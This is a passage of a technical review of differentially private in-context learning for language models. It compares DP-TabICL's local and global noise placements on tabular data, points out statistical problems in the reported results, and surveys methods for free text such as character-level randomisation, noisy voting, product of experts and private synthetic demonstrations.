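In the gradient picture, noise in the features weakens the similarity between a demonstration and the question. If each yes-or-no answer counts as +1 or −1, randomising multiplies the average similarity by p − q, where p is the chance of a true answer and q the chance of a false one. If the model initially favours neither label, randomising the label multiplies the average push by p − q again. With 13 attributes at ε = 10, these two effects leave 13% of the original push. Eight randomised rows would then carry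 about as much useful information as one true row, and each would still add its own random push.

Changing the inputs of demonstrations can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered only the inputs of examples and gave each altered input its correct label. Accuracy fell on sentiment, logic and arithmetic problems, most for smaller models, harder tasks and prompts with more altered examples. Randomised response is a harsher change because it alters the input without updating the label.

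Carey and colleagues added a reconstruction step to repair this incoherence, but it works only at large privacy budgets. At small budgets, the rebuilt rows look coherent but are mostly noise, and the model predicts best when it ignores them.

All the values in a noisy prototype describe the same group, so its label usually fits its features, but it doesn't show how the group's members differ. Suppose that patients with a disease average 140 on a blood test and healthy patients average 110. Two prototypes suggest a cut-off near 125, which is sensible if both groups vary equally. If healthy patients vary much more, the best cut-off is higher, but the prototypes don't show that variation.

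Averages can also hide a pattern altogether. If a disease mainly affects the very young and the very old, the average patient is middle-aged, so the prototype of the sick group describes someone at unusually low risk. To show the pattern, the curator would need to split the groups by age, but smaller groups have noisier averages. Averaging can also remove rare classes. In the bank table, 88% of customers have one label, so a single prototype for the whole table takes that label and the other never appears in the prompt.

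Noise in a prototype also moves a whole example in one direction, with no other examples to cancel it. A model that followed the two printed prototypes of Californian housing blocks would learn that richer areas have cheaper homes. This is close to the consistent false rules that Li and colleagues tested, and only the model's prior knowledge of house prices counteracts it.

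## Which placement gave better accuracy when the two were compared?

In the main test of both placements, the result depended on which of two language models was used. With the larger model, prototypes from a trusted curator predicted better on tables whose two labels are about equally common, while randomised rows usually predicted better on tables where one label dominates. With the smaller model, prototypes also did better on most of the imbalanced tables. The test measured plain accuracy, which can be high on an imbalanced table even if a program always predicts the more common label.

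### What Carey and colleagues ran

Carey and colleagues tested DP-TabICL's local and global methods on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, open language models that Meta released in 2023, without fine-tuning them. The results date from 2024, and both models are now far behind the best models. Models that learn more from correct examples also tend to learn more from false ones, so the same noise might reduce a newer model's accuracy more.

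Four of the eight tables are roughly balanced. The most common label covers 50% of Californian housing blocks (Calhousing), 51% of jungle chess endgames (Jungle) and 55% of heart patients (Heart). Carey and colleagues give 60% for diabetes patients (Diabetes), but the correct figure is 65%, since 500 of the 768 women in that table did not have the disease. In the four unbalanced tables, the most common label covers 70% of cars, 75% of census records (Adult), 75% of blood donors and 88% of bank customers.

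Carey and colleagues made demonstrations from 80% of each table and, to save computing time, tested on only part of the rest. The test set has 1,506 people for Adult but only 112 for the blood donors, and an accuracy measured on 112 people has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They ran each system with 1, 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, at ε = 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 and without noise, and report the average of five runs. Even without noise, the local system reduces every value to yes or no and the global system averages each group.

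The baselines are two simple classifiers, logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each class by the average and spread of every feature. For the local comparison, Carey and colleagues trained both on the whole reconstructed table. For the global comparison, they used versions from IBM's Diffprivlib library, which train on the true rows and add noise during training. The baselines therefore learned from hundreds or thousands of rows, while the language model got at most eight demonstrations.

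### Five results at ε = 1, and the advice

These are accuracies in percent for Llama-2-13B, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Table and k | Share of the commoner label | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, k = 4 | 55 | 62 ± 4 | 76 ± 3 |
| Diabetes, k = 2 | 65 | 64 ± 10 | 71 ± 8 |
| Calhousing, k = 8 | 50 | 57 ± 9 | 65 ± 6 |
| Adult, k = 2 | 75 | 73 ± 9 | 57 ± 2 |
| Bank, k = 2 | 88 | 88 ± 2 | 84 ± 6 |

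Based on the variation between runs, the accuracy gap is about six standard errors on Heart and about four on Adult. The gaps on the other three datasets are under two standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

Based on results like these, Carey and colleagues recommend the local system for unbalanced tables with at least two demonstrations, and the global system for balanced tables and for unbalanced tables with only one demonstration. They say they are not claiming that either system is better overall.

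The two systems differ in more than where they add noise. The local system reduces both the individual rows in its prompt and the query to yes-or-no answers, while the global system's prompt holds group averages in real units and an exact query. These other differences seem to cause the Heart gap, because it is 15 points without noise (60% against 75%) and 14 points at ε = 1. The Diabetes gap at k = 2 is also wider without noise, at 11 points instead of 7. Carey and colleagues did not test prototypes with yes-or-no features or individual rows with exact values, so we can't tell from their data which difference matters most.

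### The advice fails on the smaller model

The full results allow 160 comparisons for each model at budgets from 1 to 50. The table counts how often each system was ahead in each group, using accuracies printed to two decimals. The 13B results come from the main experiment, and the 7B results come from Carey and colleagues' supplementary tables.

| Tables and k | Advice | 13B: local ahead | 13B: global ahead | 7B: local ahead | 7B: global ahead |
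|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, k of 2 or more (60) | Local | 44 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Unbalanced, k = 1 (20) | Global | 3 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Balanced, any k (80) | Global | 11 | 64 | 32 | 36 |

The remaining comparisons are ties. The advice is a fair summary of the Llama-2-13B results, although at ε = 1 the local system leads in only 7 of the 12 comparisons on unbalanced tables with two or more demonstrations. For Llama-2-7B, the advice is wrong on unbalanced tables. Nine of the local system's 12 wins on these tables are on the blood donor table, and five of those nine come from a setting in which the global system scored between 21% and 40%. On the balanced tables, the two systems perform about equally with the 7B model.

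Changing the model often affected accuracy more than changing the privacy budget. On Adult with two prototypes at ε = 1, the global system scored 57% with the 13B model and 83% with the 7B model. Raising ε to 50 increased the 13B model's score by 5 points and reduced the 7B model's by 5 points. Carey and colleagues compared the two models with a paired t-test in each of 32 settings. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 29 settings for the global system and 16 for the local system. Carey and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future research.

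The advice is not a reliable guide to choosing a system for a current model, because it describes one model from 2023 and did not hold for a smaller model in the same family.

### Giving everyone the commoner answer

In the bank table, 88% of customers did not subscribe to a term deposit, so a program that always answers "no" scores 88%, the same as the local system at ε = 1. With noise added, neither system scored above 89% on this table with either model. Logistic regression on the true rows reached only 90%.

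Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on each class. Always answering "no" gets every non-subscriber right and every subscriber wrong, so it scores 50%. Wahdany and colleagues got 74.5% on the bank table using the tabular foundation model TabPFN without privacy protection, so the table does contain a pattern worth learning. With the same setup, they got 78.1% on Adult.

Carey and colleagues report only plain accuracy, but for a few settings they give enough detail to work out the rest. On Adult at ε = 1 and k = 1, the local system's 78% consists of 74 points of correct "no" answers and 4 points of correct "yes" answers. The model answered "yes" 8% of the time, so 4 of those 8 points were wrong. It follows that 22% of the test people were high earners:

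- the model found 4 of every 22 high earners, or 18%,
- it was right about 74 of every 78 others, or 95%,
- its balanced accuracy was therefore about 57%.

Answering "no" to everyone would also have scored 78%. With four demonstrations, plain accuracy fell to 77% (68 points from correct "no" answers and 9 from correct "yes" answers), but the classifier became more useful. It now identified about 41% of high earners and classified about 87% of the others correctly, for a balanced accuracy of about 64%.

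The model's answers on Calhousing, a balanced table, were similarly one-sided. At k = 1, accuracy was 53%, and correct "yes" answers made up 43 of those 53 percentage points. Since half the blocks should get a "no", the model must have wrongly answered "yes" for another 40% of all blocks, so it answered "yes" about 83% of the time. Carey and colleagues call this random guessing and say that the model answered "yes" half the time, but a 50% "yes" rate can't be right given these figures. At k = 4, by the same arithmetic, the share of "yes" answers fell to about 20%, a larger change than the rise in accuracy from 53% to 58%.

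A system that leans towards the less common label can have very low accuracy. With eight prototypes and the 7B model, the global system was 21% accurate on the blood donor data at ε = 1. Predicting that every donor will return is about 24% accurate. Always predicting the same label gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, whichever label it is.

Averaged over all eight tables at ε = 1 and k = 1, the local system with the 13B model scored 67%, while always giving the more common label scores 66%. A collector could find the more common label privately by asking people only for their label. At ε = 1, this would estimate the label's share to within about half a percentage point on Adult and about 4 points on the blood donor table.

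### Why the local system looks better on lopsided tables

Carey and colleagues suggest that averaging works better on balanced data because a rare class may be missing from the prototypes. That explanation fits only k = 1, where the single prototype takes the more common label. With two or more prototypes, they group the records by label, so half the prototypes are meant to describe the rare class. Yet k = 1 is the only case with unbalanced data where they recommend the global system.

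The mix of labels in the prompt is a better explanation. At k = 8, half of the bank prototypes describe subscribers, but only 12% of customers subscribe. A model influenced by this mix will answer "yes" too often, which lowers plain accuracy. The 13B results fit this explanation. At ε = 1, the global system's accuracy on the bank table falls from 89% with one prototype to 84% with two, 81% with four and 66% with eight.

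The local system draws its rows at random from the rebuilt table. Once the privacy budget is large enough for that table to have roughly the right share of each label, most of the drawn rows have the more common label. With eight rows drawn from the bank table, 75% of prompts would contain at most one subscriber. With eight from the Adult table, 37% would contain at most one high earner.

*Beyond Performance* (2024) measured how prompts with uneven label counts affect a model's tendency to favour one label, using 197 two-label tasks with eight demonstrations each. The bias changed little until one label had a single example or none, and then it increased notably. Random draws from a lopsided table often produce such prompts, and the resulting bias towards "no" raises plain accuracy on the bank table.

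So the local system's lead there may come from a prompt that makes the model less useful. A bank planning a marketing campaign would prefer a classifier that is right about 70% of subscribers and 70% of everyone else to one that always answers "no", even though the first has an accuracy of 70% and the second 88%. Carey and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy, which would show which system was closer to the first classifier.

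One result on an imbalanced table clearly beats giving the same answer for every record. With the 7B model, the global system scores 83% on Adult, at least 5 points more than always answering "no" would, and the test set is large enough that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Does reconstruction cancel the noise?

The local system's accuracy does not rise as ε grows. Carey and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction essentially negates the noise. However, logistic regression trained on the same reconstructed tables did improve as ε grew. The figures below are accuracies in percent, and those for the local system use the 13B model.

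| | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 25 | ε = 50 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, local system, k = 1 | 78 | 74 | 74 | 70 | 79 | 72 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 35 | 54 | 70 | 82 | 83 | 85 |
| Heart, local system, k = 4 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 61 | 66 | 60 |
| Heart, logistic regression | 46 | 59 | 56 | 67 | 78 | 85 |

Reconstruction did not cancel the noise, or logistic regression would have done about equally well at every budget. At ε = 1 it scored 35% on Adult, far worse than always answering "no". Carey and colleagues argue that the baselines suffer more because they train on the whole estimated table, while the language model gets only a few rows from it. But a few rows drawn from a bad estimate are no more accurate than the rest of it.

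The spread of the baseline results suggests that the estimate was poor. On Adult at ε = 1, logistic regression averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is what five runs would give if one answered "no" to everyone and four answered "yes". Naive Bayes on the bank table averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 37 points, which matches three runs of constant "no" and two of constant "yes". The actual runs may have been less extreme, but the rebuilt tables apparently did not preserve even which label was more common.

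The repair of negative shares may be the cause. At small privacy budgets, it leaves positive random errors spread across both labels, so the rebuilt table is split about evenly between them, whatever the true split was.

A more likely reason for the flat results is that the 13B model gained very little from the local demonstrations. Its accuracy without noise was 60% on Heart at k = 4, slightly lower than at ε = 1, and 58% on Calhousing at k = 8, against 57% at ε = 1. Logistic regression reached 85% and 84% on the same yes-or-no features, but it was trained on a few hundred or thousand rows, while the model saw only a handful of random ones. Noise therefore had little benefit to remove, and it did not affect what the model had learned in pretraining.

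The chess endgames support this reading, because the model probably had no useful knowledge of jungle chess. Logistic regression on the rebuilt table scored 73% at every budget from 10 upwards, the same as without noise, so the table was good enough to learn from. Across the same budgets, the 13B model with randomised rows scored between 48% and 60%.

Carey and colleagues also report that at ε = 1 and k = 1 the local system significantly outperforms both baselines (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). However, the baselines averaged 51% over the eight tables, and always predicting the more common label would also have beaten them.

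Neither results table has a zero-shot row, so readers can't tell how much the demonstrations added to the model's prior knowledge. A zero-shot run uses no private data and therefore no privacy budget. It would be particularly informative here because all eight data tables are public, and text about them may have been in Llama-2's pretraining data.

### An unexplained jump when the noise disappears

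With two prototypes and the 13B model, the global system scored 57% on Adult at ε = 1, 63% at ε = 10 and 25, and 62% at ε = 50. Without noise it scored 80%. At ε = 50, the noise moves the average age of the sampled high earners by only about a month, with age limits of 0 and 120, and their average capital gain by about $70, with limits of $0 and $99,999. Removing so little noise should not add 18 points, especially when the score barely changed between ε = 10 and ε = 50. Other settings have the same jump. With eight prototypes on the bank table, the score goes from 61% to 88% when the noise is removed.

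A copying mistake would explain the 13B model's jump on Adult. For Adult, Bank and Calhousing, all 12 no-noise results that Carey and colleagues report for the global system with the 13B model are identical to those for the 7B model, including the standard deviations. Three of the four blood donor results are also identical, and the fourth pair, 68% and 32%, adds up to exactly 100%. On the other four tables, the two models' no-noise results differ, as one would expect. The 7B model has no such jump on Adult, where it scored 78% at ε = 50 and 80% without noise. The 13B model's true no-noise score with two prototypes was probably close to 62%.

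Carey and colleagues write that the local system works best on unbalanced tables except at k = 1 or when there is no noise. This problem affects the second exception, which is based on the Adult, Bank and blood donor tables, where the global figures appear to belong to the other model. On the car table, the only unbalanced one without duplicated results, the local system was ahead without noise at k = 2, 4 and 8.

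The local system's no-noise results with the 7B model also look odd. All 32 have a standard deviation of 0.00, although the system draws new demonstrations for each question. They probably come from a single run.

### Against a private classifier of the ordinary kind

Plain accuracy is most informative on the four balanced tabular datasets, so they give the fairest comparison with the Diffprivlib baselines. The table gives the average accuracy across these four, in percent. Each system's result uses the 13B model and the k that gave its best average, which inflates both averages.

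| | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | 55 | 55 |
| Local system, best k | 60 | 58 |
| Global system, best k | 65 | 65 |
| Private naive Bayes | 66 | 73 |

Private naive Bayes matches the prototypes at ε = 1 and is well ahead at ε = 10. Naive Bayes benefits from the larger budget, whereas the language model gains little from prototypes better than those at ε = 1. Private logistic regression did badly, averaging 47% at ε = 1.

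The comparison is a little unfair to the prototypes, because subsampling gives them a stronger guarantee than naive Bayes at the same stated privacy level, especially on the chess table. The language model also needs far less labelled data, which would matter if the curator had only a few dozen records, but none of these tables tests that case. Carey and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether standard private methods work for in-context learning, not to beat ordinary classifiers.

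### The 2026 retest

Wahdany and colleagues used DP-TabICL as a baseline for their own method, TabPATE, in which the curator releases synthetic rows with private labels. They ran only the global variant of DP-TabICL, with TabPFN in place of Llama-2, on five tables. Carey and colleagues had also used two of these tables, blood donors and diabetes.

TabPFN learned from simulated tables, so it has no general knowledge of donors or diabetes to make up for poor demonstrations. This makes it a stricter test of the demonstrations than a language model.

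Balanced accuracy for DP-TabICL was 51.9% at ε = 1 and 52.3% at ε = 10, compared with 76.7% for TabPFN on unprotected records. Its plain accuracy was 73.1% and 73.2%, respectively. Always predicting the more common label would score about 75% on these five tables, so plain accuracy alone could easily make a nearly useless classifier look decent.

The exact figures are suspect, however. Two other baselines, a neural network trained with differential privacy and a generator of private synthetic tables, have the same averages and standard deviations as DP-TabICL at both budgets and on both measures. Methods this different would not agree to a tenth of a point by chance. Wahdany and colleagues also list balanced accuracy for each table, but not for DP-TabICL, so readers can't check which method the shared numbers belong to. The synthetic-table generator is the most likely source, since its five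 separate scores average 51.7% and 52.1%.

The score at ε = 10 is also lower than the noise can explain. In the diabetes table, the average blood sugar reading is about 30 milligrams per decilitre higher for patients with the disease than for those without it. At ε = 10, the noise would typically move the average for the patients with the disease by less than 2. With two prototypes that accurate, simply picking the nearer one would do much better than chance. Either TabPFN makes poor use of a context with only a few rows, or the printed figure comes from another method. The retest is therefore weak evidence that noisy averages give a tabular foundation model almost no useful information, and it doesn't show how DP-TabICL ranks against the two baselines that have the same reported numbers.

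## What changes when the records are free text?

Both the local and global systems in DP-TabICL depend on the table's columns. The local system randomises the values in each column, and the global system averages them. A doctor's note has no columns, and there is no direct way to average the text of two notes. A clinic that wants to use notes as demonstrations has to find something else to randomise or average.

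Randomising a whole note as a single value does not work, because there are too many possible notes. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, consider a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows 50,000^100 texts of 100 tokens. Randomised response returns the true value half the time only if e^ε is about as large as the number of possible values. That takes ε ≈ 1,082 for a 100-token text and ε ≈ 10.8 even for a single token.

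Deleting names and addresses is simpler but guarantees little. Tang, Shin and colleagues point out in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) that someone who knows about a patient's unusual disease can still identify the patient from a note without a name.

### Randomising characters on the owner's device

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, apply randomised response to single characters, of which there are only 94 (letters, digits and punctuation). Their method has three steps:

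1. Software on the owner's device goes through the text and leaves only the spaces alone.
2. It randomises every other character, keeping the true one with probability e^ε / (93 + e^ε).
3. It sends the garbled text to a remote language model, with instructions to repair the errors and then do the task, such as writing a summary.

The guarantee of ε covers one character. Budgets add up, so a six-character word has a guarantee of 6ε and a whole note has ε times its length. The spaces stay, which also reveals the length of every word to the remote model.

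Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this on 1,304 medical records with GPT-4o mini. They treated names, places, phone numbers, record numbers and similar identifiers as sensitive, and counted how many the model restored exactly. The third column is the probability that the noise leaves a random six-character string unchanged.

| ε per character | ε for a six-character word | Random string unchanged | Sensitive terms restored | Other words restored |
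|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 30 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 33 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 36 | 28.8% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 6.5 | 39 | 45.6% | 64.0% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 48 | 83.2% | 85.3% | 95.4% |

At ε = 5.5, the summary of the repaired text was about 80% similar to the summary of the original, measured by comparing their embeddings. Asking the model to repair the text a second time raised the share of restored sensitive terms from 17.9% to only 19.3%.

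The noise is the same for every character, so the gap between the last two columns comes from the model's knowledge of language. The model can turn "cbrr/MpondenXe" back into "correspondence", but it has little basis for recovering a garbled surname. This repair is post-processing, so it doesn't break the guarantee, but it shows how weak the guarantee is for whole words. At ε = 33 for a six-character word, the guarantee allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 200 trillion, and a rare name stays hidden mainly because it is hard to guess.

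Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider weak protection of common words desirable because it keeps the text useful, but the secret in a medical note is often a common word, such as "depression". Diagnoses are among the words that the model restored 70% of the time. Their method therefore hides a patient's identity better than the medical details in the note.

### Randomising words and documents

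Other local methods replace whole words. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version that turns each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning, adds random noise and converts the result back into a word. The guarantee weakens as the distance between words grows. For two words at distance d, the probabilities of the same output differ by a factor of at most e^(εd). An observer can hardly tell whether the original was "flu" or "cold", but may easily tell that it was not "fracture".

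Their system lets a remote model answer questions about noisy documents of up to a million tokens. The model reads each document in pieces and updates a short summary as it goes. The owner's device keeps a private list of the substitutions and uses it to restore the true words in the answer. This works well for someone asking about their own document. A clinic that collects other people's randomised notes as demonstrations has no such list, and having one would make it a trusted curator.

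Private paraphrasing protects a whole document at once. A language model on the owner's device rewrites the text, choosing each token at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where the score measures how well the token fits and T is the temperature. If all scores lie within a range of width R, each token uses a privacy budget of at most 2R/T, and these budgets add up over the document.

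That sum grows quickly. If the other 49,999 tokens all have the lowest possible score, R/T has to be about 10.8 for the best token to be chosen half the time. This makes ε about 22 per token and about 2,200 for a 100-token paraphrase. If the owner instead wants ε = 10 for the whole paraphrase, R/T is 0.05, so the best token is only 5% more likely than the worst one and the output would be close to random words.

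*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text unchanged. Users mark the sensitive details in a prompt, and an intermediary mixes the real prompt with decoys that contain other plausible details. On three benchmarks, the answers scored over 20% higher than those from earlier local methods. The protection covers only the marked details, and in the basic version the intermediary must not collude with the company that runs the model.

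### Why one guarantee fits language poorly

Adding the same noise to every word doesn't account for how much each detail matters to the task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured this by deleting one sensitive statement at a time from 384 prompts and having another model score Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. In prompts that asked the model to carry out a task, deleting a detail about the user's social relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average, while deleting a health detail raised it by 0.19.

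They also found that, for health details in these prompts, replacing a detail with an invented one scored 14 points lower than deleting it, because the model took the invented detail as fact. This is a problem for local randomisation, which hides a word by replacing it with a false one and does not mark the change.

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue against a single privacy guarantee for all prompts, because what counts as private depends on the situation. More than three quarters of the 31 research papers they reviewed proposed a method meant for every use. Many of the papers used differential privacy, but none of the 11 publicly available tools they examined did. Those tools mostly ran a model locally, removed sensitive words or relied on secure hardware.

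The choice of privacy unit makes the problem worse. A guarantee for each character or word gives little protection to the document as a whole, while a strong guarantee for the document leaves almost no readable text. A trusted curator has more options because it can combine many people's notes into one text.

### Writing artificial demonstrations by noisy vote

Tang and colleagues have a curator write new demonstrations, such as an encyclopedia article about a school, that resemble the private records without copying any of them.

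1. Draw a random sample of the real articles about schools and split it into M groups.
2. Put each group into a separate prompt, together with the text written so far, and ask a language model for the probability of each possible next token.
3. Keep only the 100 tokens that the model considers most likely without seeing any private articles.
4. Add up the M sets of probabilities, add noise and pick the token with the highest total.
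5. Append that token and repeat with a fresh sample until the text is complete.

Each record is in at most one group per token, so it can change only one of the M sets of probabilities. If most groups give "College" a high probability as the next word, noise scaled to a single group's contribution will rarely change the outcome. A detail found in only one record can raise the probability of a word in at most one group, so that word will probably not be chosen. Subsampling the records afresh for each token strengthens the privacy guarantee, but every token still uses some of the privacy budget.

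The curator can reuse the finished examples for any number of questions without further privacy loss, since that is post-processing. The curator has to trust the model that writes the examples, because it is given the true records, but the model that later answers questions can belong to another company.

The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-3 Babbage, a small model by current standards, with four demonstrations. The tasks were classifying news articles (AGNews), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and questions (TREC), and picking out a film's genre or director from a sentence. In the second column, the model wrote its own demonstrations from an instruction, without private data.

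| Task | No examples | Model's own examples | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 47.9 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Encyclopedia, 14 topics | 30.4 | 60.4 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| Questions, 6 types | 35.4 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| Film genre | 17.2 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| Film director | 47.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 80.1 |

At ε = 1, the private examples came close to the unprotected result on the encyclopedia and question tasks. The model's own examples, shown in the second column, are the more serious challenge to the method. On news, they were more accurate than the private examples at ε = 1. On the encyclopedia task with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, they reached 90.4%, compared with 87.2% for private examples at ε = 4 and 88.9% for real records. A more capable model may therefore need no private records for a task about public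 knowledge. Private records should matter more for tasks that depend on local facts or conventions, which these benchmarks do not test.

In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) have the curator average the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the free-form records. They run each group of records through the model, cap each group's contribution, average over the groups and add noise once. For each later question, they overwrite some of the model's activations with these noisy averages, so the release is also reusable.

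One method has been tested on images paired with questions. At ε = 1, its accuracy on blind users' questions about their photographs was about 50%, compared with 55% without privacy and 35% without examples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which commercial model providers don't usually give.

### Adding noise to every answer

Wu and colleagues leave the demonstrations unchanged and add noise when combining the model's answers. For each question, the curator draws a small random sample of records, splits it into ten groups of four, and puts each group in a separate prompt with the question. Each of the ten answers is a vote for a label. The curator adds noise to each label's count and returns the label with the highest noisy count. The idea comes from PATE, in which models trained on separate groups of records vote on a label.

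Every answer draws on the true records and so uses some of the privacy budget. Wu and colleagues set the total to cover 10,000 questions, which is possible because each answer uses only a random sample of the records. With 40 of 8,000 records sampled per question, a given record contributes to about 50 of the 10,000 answers, and outsiders don't know which ones.

On news topics with GPT-3 Babbage, the private system's accuracy was 75.5% at ε = 1 and 81.0% at ε = 3, compared with 52.6% without examples. It beat a single unprotected prompt with four examples, which got 68.8%, because it combined votes from ten prompts. The same vote without noise got 82.2%. On question types, the private system got 24.5% at ε = 1, compared with 23.0% without examples and 27.0% without privacy, so the demonstrations could add little.

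Voting doesn't work well when the answer is a sentence, since ten prompts will rarely produce the same one. Wu and colleagues instead count the words in the answers, privately select the most common ones and ask the model to write a reply using them. They tested this with OpenLLaMA-13B on questions about scanned documents, scoring answers by their word overlap with the correct answer. The score was 59.9 at ε = 1, compared with 19.1 without examples and 50.7 with one unprotected example.

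### Product of experts

A vote discards information, because a model that is 51% sure counts as much as one that is 99% sure. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, keep the probabilities. They prompt the model once for each private example, then multiply the resulting probabilities for each possible answer, which is the same as adding their logarithms. This combination is a product of experts. To limit the influence of any one example, they keep each logarithm between −γ and 0, with γ = 2, and draw the answer at random:

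P(answer y) ∝ exp( (ε / 2γ) × Σ clipped log p(y | example j, question) ).

(Their formula for clipping sets values below −2 to zero, which would give the least likely answers the best score. Elsewhere they describe raising low probabilities to 13.5%, which corresponds to −2 and is presumably what they ran.)

These are accuracies in percent at ε = 4 with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

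| Method | Private records | News | Encyclopedia | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| Artificial examples (Tang and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| Noisy vote (Wu and colleagues) | 8 | 65.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Noisy vote (Wu and colleagues) | 25 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 76.7 |
| Product of experts | 8 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Product of experts | 25 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 78.8 |
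| No privacy | 25 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Romijnders and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 30 points over earlier private methods. This is the gain over the noisy vote with four private examples, averaged over these three tasks and school arithmetic problems. On the three tasks in the table, the gain over the vote is about 2 points with 25 examples, and the gain over the artificial examples is about 5 points with eight. The pattern was the same with Llama-3.1-8B, and in arithmetic the product of experts scored 40.9% with eight examples, compared with 20.3% for the vote.

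The budgets in the table also cover different amounts of use. For the product of experts, ε = 4 covers a single one-token answer. Romijnders and colleagues asked 100 questions of each set of private examples, which adds up to ε = 400 under sequential composition. For the artificial examples, ε = 4 covers any number of questions, though they note that this guarantee treats the labels as public.

Suppose a curator using the product of experts spreads ε = 4 over 100 questions, which leaves ε = 0.04 for each. If each of 25 examples gives the right answer a probability of 90% and every wrong answer the minimum of 13.5%, the right answer is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as each wrong one. With four possible topics, the system would be right about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The product of experts therefore suits a handful of private examples and very few questions,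 and artificial examples are a better fit for a service that many people use.

### Similar records and public data

Retrieving the records most similar to the question improves accuracy, but the curator loses the privacy protection of random sampling. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, keep a separate privacy budget for each record. Their system runs the retrieved records through Wu and colleagues' noisy vote and stops using a record once its budget runs out.

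With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, their method was more accurate than randomly sampled examples on news topics and question types. It also beat the keyword method on document questions with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and on reading comprehension with Llama 3.3 70B. On question types, the advantage shrank as ε fell to 0.5, where the noise was about as large as the ten votes.

In the two classification tests, each record could contribute to only one answer. With 40 records per question, a curator with 8,000 records would run out after 200 questions, and the records most relevant to popular questions would be used up first. Koskela and colleagues used 200 test questions, so their results don't show how accuracy changes as the useful records run out.

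Joo, Koh and Jung (2025), in *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, use public data to keep private text from reaching the user directly. They answer each question with 100 prompts containing private examples and 100 containing public ones. They then group all the answers by meaning, add noise to the groups and represent each large group by the closest answer from a public prompt. The model picks the best of these public answers. Each question still uses some of the privacy budget.

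They tested their system on patients' questions to doctors, using GPT-3.5-turbo to answer and GPT-4o to grade the answers from 1 to 5. At ε = 1 it scored 2.82, compared with 2.52 for the keyword method without public data and 2.86 for four unprotected private examples. Four public examples from a different medical website scored 2.75 without any private data, and had more word overlap with the doctor's real answer, at 28.3 against 25.9 for the system. The private records contributed little to this task at ε = 1. They helped more with summarising chat conversations, where Davinci-002 had an overlap score of 36.6 at ε = 1 and 32.5 with public examples alone.

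### No test of both placements on the same text

None of these studies ran a local and a global method on the same text task with the same model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared their method with another local method and with software that deletes identifiers. Romijnders and colleagues compared only methods that rely on a trusted curator. The closest comparison is the loose one described earlier, on film reviews, between LDP-ICL's randomised labels and the noisy vote.

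Such a test would be unfair even if the stated budgets matched, because the budgets apply to different amounts of text. In a note of 200 six-character words, character-level noise at ε = 5.5 protects each character, which adds up to ε = 6,600 for the whole note. The artificial examples at ε = 1 protect the whole note, apart from its label. If the local method had to meet ε = 1 for the whole note, each of the 1,200 characters would get a budget of less than 0.001, and the released text would be almost pure noise.
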